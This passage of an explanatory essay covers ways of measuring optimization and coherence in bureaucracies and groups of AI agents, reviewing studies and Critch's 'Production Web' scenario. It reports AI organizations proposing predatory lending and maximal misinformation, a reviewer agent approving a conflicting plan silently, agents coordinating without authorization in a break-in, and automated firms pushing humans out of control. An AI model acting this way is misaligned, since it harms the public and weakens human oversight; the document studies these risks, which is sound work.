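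The Czech Republic returned all ten letters within 90 days. The United Kingdom returned nine, but only two within 90 days, according to Chong and colleagues.

| Goal | Czech Republic | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Return the letter | 7.5 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Return it within 90 days | 15.0 bits | 0.1 bits |

The British score almost disappears when speed counts, although the letters are the same.

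The assumption that letters are independent also matters. If every postal service were average and each letter were a separate draw, we would expect fewer than one country out of 159 to return all ten letters, but 21 did, so postal services clearly differ. An investigator could instead use a randomly chosen country's postal service as the baseline. The chance of getting all ten letters back would then be 21 in 159, or only 2.9 bits. This is a practical way to measure how much better a service does than one picked at random from around the world. A baseline with no postal service would give any success an infinite score, as the baseline without trade did for the umbrellas.

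### Swapping the officials who buy things

The letter test treats a postal service as a single unit. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studies the officials and organizations within a state, using goods bought by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. A purchase involves an organization, such as a school or hospital, and a procurement officer who runs the auction. Their job is to follow the rules and pay as little as possible for the specified goods, so price is a usable way to rank outcomes.

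To compare similar purchases, Best and colleagues used software to sort 16 million of them into narrow categories based on the wording of the contracts. They then relied on officers changing jobs or working for several organizations at once. On average, they observed each officer with 5.2 organizations and each organization with 4.8 officers.

Best and colleagues found 65,000 cases in which an organization changed officers, each of which serves as a swap test. They judged each officer by the prices he or she obtained for other organizations at about the same time. When an organization replaced an officer from the worst quarter with one from the best quarter, prices fell by an average of 18%. They fell at the time of the swap, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Swaps in the other direction raised prices by a similar amount. In the sociologist Max Weber's ideal bureaucracy, where officials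 apply rules like parts of a machine, changing officers would not affect prices.

To separate the two influences, Best and colleagues modelled the logarithm of each price as

$$\text{log price} = \text{item} + \text{officer} + \text{organization} + \text{chance}$$

where the item term covers things like the type of good, the quantity, the month and the region. If an officer pays too much wherever he works, the model attributes the extra cost to him. If a hospital pays too much whichever officer it works with, the model attributes it to the hospital.

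Best and colleagues report that officers and organizations account for 39% of the variation in prices for the same good, split about equally. This figure compares standard deviations, which don't add up as shares should. Converting the estimates to variances, which do add up, gives a smaller number.

| Source of price differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Officers | 4% |
| Organizations | 7% |
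| Better officers tending to work with better organizations | 3% |
| Everything else | 85% |

Even these shares are uncertain. In a 2018 version, Best and colleagues gave 60% where the published paper gives 39%. The estimated link between good officers and good organizations ranges from strongly negative to moderately positive, depending on how the method corrects for noise. The categories may also still contain different goods, since prices within a category typically differed from the average by a factor of more than three. Best and colleagues could match medicines by barcode, and prices for these varied much less. Officers and organizations explained between 4% and 18% of the variance in medicine prices, depending on the method.

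Best and colleagues calculate that if the worst quarter of officers and organizations performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would save about $10 billion a year. They also found that officers and organizations that paid less tended to do better at avoiding delays, cost overruns and substandard products, which is some evidence that they weren't getting low prices by neglecting other goals.

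A purchase by an orphanage in Saratov suggests how officials affect prices. The officer buying winter boots disqualified a supplier whose application left out the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the final price was less than 10% below the orphanage's maximum. In general, effective officers attracted and admitted more bidders. Best and colleagues could predict very little about which officers were effective from regional levels of corruption.

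A decomposition like this explains differences in prices, not their level. An auction rule that halves every price causes no differences between officers, so it accounts for none of the variance, however much it contributes to the optimization. An investigator has to change the rule to measure its contribution.

For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers of certain goods by paying winning bidders who offered foreign-made goods only 85% of their bid. The rule lowered prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officers applied it, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Best and colleagues explain this with a model in which ineffective officers make auctions expensive to enter, so few firms take part, and a preference that encourages local firms to join adds needed competition. Effective officers already have enough bidders. The effect of a rule depends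 on who is using it, as it did with the AI traders who did well under some market rules and badly under others.

### Management and unfinished projects

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) examines which ways of managing officials in Nigeria are associated with finishing public projects. It combines a survey of management practices in the responsible agencies with independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 projects were, so the agencies weren't assessing their own work.

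Agencies that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in Ghana, using progress reports on 3,600 projects.

Neither result proves that monitoring does harm. An agency might monitor its staff more closely because its projects are failing, or it might have been given the hardest projects. The World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better* notes that the Nigerian study wasn't an experiment and describes how Rasul and Rogger tried to rule out such explanations. Officials had little say over where they worked, and neither their characteristics nor the allocation of projects was related to management practices. A statistical model also gave no sign that completion rates were driving the choice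 of practices.

Goodhart's law is one possible explanation for the result. A supervisor can check attendance or paperwork more easily than whether an official has solved a problem with a contractor, so officials who are closely monitored may put more effort into what the supervisor can see. If so, measuring an agency can change how it behaves, and an investigator should avoid giving officials a score to aim for during the study.

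Completion is useful as a measure of optimization because an outsider can verify it. But the ordering counts a finished well as a success even if the village didn't need one. The comparison is also between agencies, so it shows which of them do better but not how much would get built if none of them existed.

### Do agencies pursue one consistent goal?

Each of these studies measures how well officials achieve one chosen goal. Coherence differs from this because it is how well all of a system's behaviour fits a single, consistent goal. A ministry can be good at building roads and still work against itself, for example by subsidizing a crop with one budget and paying farmers to stop growing it with another. Its members may each be consistent and still produce contradictory decisions as a group, like the committee in the discursive dilemma.

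In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey on whether more intelligent things are more coherent. He was testing a common assumption about AI risk, that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly. Four people listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, based on how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing "a single fixed utility function" and how far it avoided undermining itself.

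Within each category, including organizations, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He also suggests that internal rules may let an organization direct many people towards a more coherent goal than one person could manage alone.

The survey is weak evidence about real organizations. Its 11 raters were all researchers who knew Sohl-Dickstein and had similar backgrounds. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. At least one rated every organization as more intelligent than any individual human, reasoning that organizations consist of humans. Sohl-Dickstein adds that clever behaviour may seem incoherent only because people can't follow it. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have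 goals that are harder to guess.

Even if the pattern is real, less coherent organizations may have more optimization power. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented numbers, a charity that coherently applies 90% of its 10 units of capability has an effective capability of 9, while a ministry that coherently applies only 20% of its 1,000 units has 200. One commenter on a later critique made a similar point about Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable.

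### Separating bias from variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a formula. They gave AI models the same task many times and split the average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

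Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but no more coherent, and sometimes less, on hard ones. Combining several answers reduced the variance, although this is difficult when an action can't be undone. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal.

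The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's measure doesn't match what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. A nearly perfect model could count as very incoherent if its few tiny errors were random, but that score wouldn't show whether it pursued dangerous goals. The critique also points out that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size.

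In a reply, the research team accepted part of this criticism. They proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The measure can still be useful under that narrower description because it distinguishes random mistakes from systematic ones.

### Could the formula work for an agency?

The letter test provides something close to repeated decisions, since all ten letters to a country set the same task and had the same right answer. If we count a returned letter as 1 and a lost one as 0, and a service returns a share p of its letters, then the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

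$$\text{incoherence} = p$$

So for a yes-or-no task, incoherence equals the success rate. Russia, which returned no letters, scores 0 and counts as perfectly coherent. The United Kingdom, which returned nine, scores 0.9. The Czech Republic gets no score because it made no errors. The formula correctly classifies the United Kingdom's one lost letter as an occasional slip, but ranking postal services by coherence would nearly reverse their ranking by success rate.

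The formula is more informative when an agency decides many kinds of cases. For example, three permit offices might each make the right decision 80% of the time.

| Office | Incoherence |
|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance of deciding any case correctly | 0.8 |
| Always right about 80% of cases, always wrong about the other 20% | 0 |
| Approves everything, when 80% of buildings are safe | 0 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these offices. The formula identifies the first, where an applicant's result depends on luck and a second opinion might help, but it can't separate the second from the third. The second may have a mistaken rule, such as refusing every timber building, while the third isn't assessing buildings at all. An investigator could tell these two apart by checking whether the decision changes with the building.

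Getting an agency to decide the same case more than once is difficult in practice. Researchers can clear an AI model's memory between runs, but a permit office would probably notice if it received the same application ten times. Researchers usually give identical files to several officials who don't confer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe such a test at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). When two underwriters priced the same risk, their quotes typically differed by 55%, although executives had expected about 10%.

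Such a test would also show that bias and variance depend on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. Suppose one caseworker refuses every borderline application and another approves every one. Each is consistent, so any error either makes is all bias. But if the office assigns applications to the two at random, each borderline applicant has an even chance of getting the right decision, so half of the office's error is variance and half is bias. Sending each caseworker some files twice, months apart, would show how much of the variance comes from differences between caseworkers and how much from individual caseworkers changing their minds.

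The formula also requires a right answer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Postal rules give one for an undeliverable letter, but experts may disagree about whether an unusual building is safe, and an agency with several goals may have no single right decision. The investigator can still report how much decisions on identical files vary without knowing which decision was right.

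## Measuring a group of AI agents

Investigators can rerun a group of AI agents under changed conditions, as with the invented programming team. They can also give the whole job to a single agent and compare the results.

Researchers have used these advantages to ask whether a group achieves more than its members, whether the extra performance depends on how the members interact, and whether the group does things that its members wouldn't do alone. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another for the same group. If ten agents each translate one chapter of a book, they finish sooner than one agent would, but the result doesn't depend on how they interact.

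### Which member does the group have to beat?

Suppose four agents score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test, and together they score 75. The group beats its members' average of 65 but not its best member's 80. Organizational psychologists call it weak synergy when a group beats its average member and strong synergy when it at least matches its best. An investigator can also compare the group with a single agent given as much computing as the whole group. The choice of baseline determines how much of the result counts as the group's own achievement.

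Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016), in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, compared groups of ten simple programs with one such program working alone. They used a universal intelligence test, which should suit any kind of agent and grades tasks by the complexity of the pattern behind them. The programs moved around a grid and could see only the neighbouring squares. A good object and an evil object followed repeating routes on the grid, and the programs gained points near the good object and lost points near the evil one. A group's score was the average of its members' scores, with a maximum of 1.

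| Programs | About 100 squares | About 900 squares |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ten that leave signals for one another | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Ten that follow whoever sees the highest reward | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ten that copy an all-knowing program when they can see it | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Ten that pool everything they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Copying the all-knowing program worked best on the small grid but poorly on the large one, where the others seldom met it. Pooling made a group five times as effective as a lone program on the large grid. But ten programs also see up to ten times as many squares, so a single program that could see more squares might have done just as well.

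### Teams that hold back their experts

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested for strong synergy in teams of four language models with no assigned roles. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five tests.

| Test | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best single model | At least one member right |
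|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. These figures compare the first column of scores with the last, so "best member" means whichever model was right on each question. This standard is very demanding, because even if four agents guessed at random on four-option questions and each got 25% right, at least one of them would be right 68% of the time, and they could not work out which one by discussing the question.

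The teams fell short of the best single model by at most two questions on every test except MATH-500. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But they had help that a real team wouldn't get, because the researchers chose the model that did best on each question as the expert for that question.

The stronger evidence comes from exercises that psychologists designed for people. In one, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon, and only one agent, the expert, has NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's alone, and 82% larger when everyone knew who the expert was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

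The transcripts suggest why the AI teams didn't. If the expert put the heating unit near the bottom of the list and another agent wanted it near the top, a third would propose a position in between. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Compromising also protected teams from a saboteur, because they averaged away its bad ranking too. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't test this. The exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

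### One agent with the same computing

A group usually does more calculation than one agent, which could explain its advantage. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should win if both have the same budget. Let C be everything the single agent can see, Y the right answer, and M the messages that members of a group would write on the basis of C. Processing information can't add to what it reveals about the answer, so

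$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

An agent with all of C could always write the messages itself and then answer as the group would have.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, and gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens (the word fragments a model writes while reasoning). With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% correct, and the best kind of group, in which two agents criticized each other's answers, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, that kind of group averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens were too few for useful reasoning.

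The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees. Real models lose track of details in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when this happens. The inequality also assumes that one agent could see everything. In a vegetable market, each trader knows things about their own customers that nobody else does, so no single agent has all of C and could be compared with the market.

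Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, task and organization. The groups' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis, to 70.0% worse, on a planning task where each step depends on the last. Extra agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The 80.8% gain came from a group with a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, so it may be weaker evidence about groups with no central agent. Groups whose members communicated directly did 9.2% better than a single agent on web browsing.

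Researchers also define "equal computing" in different ways. Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) objects that they don't describe a limit on each run. That paper limits each run and counts only the tokens that agents write. In its pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so a limit on all tokens would mainly penalize groups for giving every member the same instructions. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) instead counts each message twice, once for writing it and once for reading it. Someone who pays for the computing may prefer this method, because reading costs money too.

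The dispute is still open. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) contrasts Tran and Kiela's argument with a proof that a group's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer, and with a system that completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a separate model call. The two sides make different assumptions about what each agent can see and how well it uses that information.

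### Agents that pay one another

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the coordinator with payments. Each agent has instructions for when to offer to act and what to do. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents offering to act takes its turn and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act also collects the reward for the result.

Suppose a planner bids 3, an agent that carries out the plan bids 5, and a checker bids 6. The planner pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from the second agent, so it gains 2. The second agent receives 6 from the checker, so it gains 1. If the answer is right, the checker receives 10 and gains 4. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6 and the other two still make a profit. But a checker that keeps losing money goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays for bad plans. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies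 of themselves, and new agents replace the bankrupt ones.

The system's prices are less flexible than a real market's. An agent's bid never changes, and a new agent bids slightly more than its highest rival so that it gets at least one try. Prices therefore adjust only as some agents survive and others fail.

On a set of mathematics problems, agents that could each write only short passages improved from 15.9% to 57.0% correct in their best run. Their average across runs was 43.9%, which is worse than the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent using the same model. Picking the best of several runs is itself a form of optimization, and it should be attributed to whoever picks the run, not to the group of agents.

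The economy did better on financial research, where each agent could use only one of four tools. It averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all four tools.

| Version of the economy | Average on financial research |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.5% |
| No auction | 48.0% |
| No copies of successful agents | 33.5% |
| No replacements that learn from failed agents | 26.0% |

Performance therefore seems to depend mostly on renewing the population and less on the auction. The population was selected over many training tasks, and the single agent in this comparison had no equivalent training, so part of the gain may come from practice. Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all the tools to see if it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to one copy, while the specialists kept spreading.

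### Is the extra performance a property of the whole?

Suppose a hallway has a switch at each end, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help to predict whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. This is synergy in the informational sense, as in the example of the buyer and seller whose two prices had to match.

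Information decomposition divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. Suppose two agents have to predict the hallway light.

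| What the agents can see | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the light | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| One sees the light, the other sees nothing | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Each sees a different switch | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

We can measure what each source alone reveals about Y and what the two reveal together, but this gives only three equations for four unknowns. The investigator therefore has to define one of the unknowns. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

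This works for the light but can go wrong elsewhere. Suppose the agents have to predict the positions of both switches instead. Each agent knows one bit and together they know two, so the rule counts one bit as redundant and one as synergistic. Yet the agents have no information in common, and combining what they know only means writing two facts side by side. It would make more sense to call both bits unique. In general,

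$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - I(X_1; Y) - I(X_2; Y) + \mathrm{Red}$$

so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount.

### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these ideas to a game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

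Agents that all respond in the same way tend to fail. If the total is 20 too high and each of the ten agents lowers its number by 5, the total ends up 30 too low. They do better if some make large changes and others keep their numbers the same.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition got only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also had an invented name, occupation and personality. In the last condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

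One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's error V predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses X₁ to X₁₀ do:

$$I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

A positive result indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. If all ten agents carried the same single bit about the next error, the sum would count it ten times, and the result could be as low as −9.

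Another test measures how much synergistic information pairs of agents carry about their own next guesses. As with predicting both switches, two agents that ignore each other could appear to have synergy. Riedl therefore compares the scores with those from shuffled records, some of which keep each agent's pattern over time but shift it relative to the other agents' patterns. As a further check, Riedl uses the smaller-of-two rule, describing it as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But by the equation above, overestimating redundancy should raise the estimate of synergy, so the rule would not be conservative.

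Both tests found synergy in all three conditions. For the group's error, the evidence comes from combining many groups, because only about 3.5% of them passed the usual 5% threshold on their own, fewer than expected by chance. Personas made agents differ more consistently from one another. Sets of three agents were clearly informative about the group's next error only when agents were instructed to think about others, and even then the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. The instruction seems to have aligned the agents with one another more than it created complex teamwork.

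The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the game, because the agents have to pursue the same total while responding differently from one another. Riedl doesn't claim that ten agents beat one. A single agent that named the whole total could halve the range with each guess.

### Defending the method

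*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This is stricter than common usage, in which "emergence" often means little more than that a group did surprisingly well. Anyone who claims emergence would have to name the parts and the outcome, so others could check the claim. Riedl developed the test for agent groups and is therefore defending his own work.

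The full calculation is impractical for six or more sources, so researchers usually study pairs or triplets and may miss synergy among larger sets. No definition of redundancy suits every case, because some of the properties people want from it contradict one another. The theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, so an investigator could count a whole team of agents, a single agent or a piece of an agent's neural network as one part.

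They answer the objection that simpler measures would be enough by saying that researchers can keep using them, but need to distinguish redundancy from synergy to interpret the results. This is persuasive for a group of identical agents, because copies that behave identically can add only redundancy, however many there are. Redundancy is still useful because a group can lose a member without losing the information, whereas synergy can disappear when one member fails.

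Synergy doesn't measure optimization power, though. The hallway light has as much synergy as one bit allows, but the switches aren't steering towards anything. The ten translators might have no synergy, yet they produce a book that would almost never come about by chance.

### Organizations that earn more and behave worse

Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same tasks to single agents and to groups of agents with different roles in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). Ten of the 12 tasks were for a consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Each of these ten was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. The other two tasks were for a software team. In one, the team had to choose news articles in a setting where false stories attracted more views.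 In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as sending them home.

A language model graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics grade measured how well the proposals followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the code and counted views, costs, false stories and missed cases. With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents.

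In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling such targeting predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The organization proposed finding customers in poor areas, offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and reducing attention from regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

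We can turn this into optimization power by using the single agent's runs as the baseline. There were 15 runs of each consultancy task. If one single-agent run in 15 made at least as good a business proposal as the organization, the organization would score 3.9 bits. If none did, the score would probably be higher, but we can't tell how much higher from 15 runs. If we ranked the same proposals by ethics instead, the organization would score close to zero, because nearly every single-agent run was at least as ethical.

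Refusals account for about 22% of the gap in ethics scores, because a refusal gets a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics, and 2.27 points higher with all refusals removed.

Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the ethics of the organizations' proposals 0.38 on average and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The language model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap. The human raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law.

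### How the ethics got lost

The transcripts suggest that the division of labour explains the difference between organizations and single agents. An agent assigned to forecast the bank's revenue usually did only that, while agents with broader roles were more likely to raise concerns. A single agent worked on the whole problem. In the news task, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, but organizations usually left the safeguards out.

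Concerns also failed to spread. Some agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them, so whoever wrote the final proposal heard mainly from those willing to help. In one software run, an agent sought approval for a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted.

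These explanations come from reading transcripts. How the agents are organized seems to matter little. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, arranged in hierarchies, around a hub, as equals or at random, and found only small effects. The share of agents told to ignore ethics made a clearer difference.

The choice of model mattered a lot. The table shows how far organizations scored below single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

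| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations nearly disappeared on two kinds of task, and the organizations' business advantage shrank too. On news recommendations, both became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models had no general gap. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores both as a single agent and as an organization, and organizations of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. An investigator therefore can't assume that a group will behave as ethically as its members do alone, or that it will behave worse.

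Unlike traders in a market, the agents in these organizations shared a goal, so the results apply more directly to firms and ministries. The agent that writes the final proposal might even be a central agent, which a swap test on that role could help determine. Agents can also coordinate without authorization. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had done so.

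### When adding agents changes the outcome

A group can depart from its members' preferences even if it has no goal of its own. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. (The lead author is Ariel Flint, not the Alex Flint who defined optimizing systems.) Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and no agent is rewarded for making the whole group agree.

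To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, then drew choices from these probabilities. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words, and the agents in each group were identical.

Groups nearly always settled on one word, but not always the one their members had preferred at the start. With 24 agents, some groups strengthened their members' initial preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference although their members had been neutral. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", even though all four models had started with nearly the same preferences. "Misalignment" in the title means this difference between the group and its members, not a conflict with human values.

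The number of agents changed the odds. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the same word this often:

| Number of agents | Groups that chose the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group. In a large group, luck mostly averages out, and small tendencies in how agents respond to their memories push the group towards the same outcome every time. Group size can also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

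The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test of ten agents could therefore give mixed results even when a population of thousands would reach the same outcome every time.

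## Whether such systems need alignment methods of their own

Most alignment research works on one AI system at a time, usually aiming for intent alignment, which means that the system tries to do what its user or owner wants. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most current methods, such as training a system on people's judgements of its answers and monitoring its written reasoning, assume a single powerful system. If a population of agents can settle on an outcome that a test of ten agents wouldn't predict, these methods may miss it.

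On the agent-centred view, they miss very little. Suppose two companies fish the same lake, and each has an AI manager that does what its owner wants. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

| | Rival keeps to a quota | Rival overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps to a quota | £5 million | £1 million |
| Company overfishes | £7 million | £2 million |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies end up overfishing. An aligned manager would foresee this, warn its owner and try to negotiate a binding agreement. The owners might still quarrel over the size of the quotas, as people always have, but they would have better advisers than before.

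Vanessa Kosoy went further and suggested that owners could ask their aligned systems to work out how AI systems should cooperate. She acknowledged that AI systems with different owners might still get stuck in a situation like the one on the lake, and that aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, in which case they could not give up much capability for safety.

### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

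Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that aligning agents one by one may not be enough. A RAAP tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. People at the front and back can swap places without changing where the group ends up. It may even be easier to talk the whole group into eating elsewhere than to talk one person into leaving the group.

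The walkers would pass both the perturbation test and the swap test, but they have agreed on where to go. In Critch's main story, the Production Web, nobody has chosen the outcome. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

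Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In a faster version, automated organizations trade in a digital currency and start covering the Earth with factories at the beginning of the second year. Critch explains why all the versions end the same way by treating competitive pressure as a control loop, somewhat like a thermostat. Whenever a company or country slows down to keep people in charge, it loses business to faster ones until it speeds up again or stops mattering. Scott Alexander had described a similar economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), comparing it to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources to mine.

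Critch's retelling of the story with different characters is like an imagined swap test. But Critch wrote all the endings, so the versions show only that the idea doesn't depend on who automates first, not that real competition is this robust.

Correcting one agent may change nothing. In the lake example, suppose an engineer retrains one manager to respect the quota whatever the rival does. Its company's profit falls to £1 million. If the company needs £2 million to repay its loans, it goes bankrupt, a new owner buys the boats, and the overfishing resumes. Critch gives a similar example, in which AI companies cut back on safety because any company that keeps its standards falls behind.

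Critch recommends aligning individual agents by giving them strong preferences against pushing people aside. He also recommends reducing competitive pressure and setting up more cooperative ways for agents to deal with one another, and considers both approaches arguably necessary. Some robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) are useful, such as a proposed market in which private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

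### Which decision would harm the shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw the Production Web as a story about ordinary misalignment. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, and he asked at what point it would use its resources in a way its shareholders would reject. He also asked why an automated chief executive that could see the shareholders were going to die wouldn't tell the board. If machines can keep themselves supplied with electricity, he argued, machines that worked for people could put the same effort into supplying food and oxygen.

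Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

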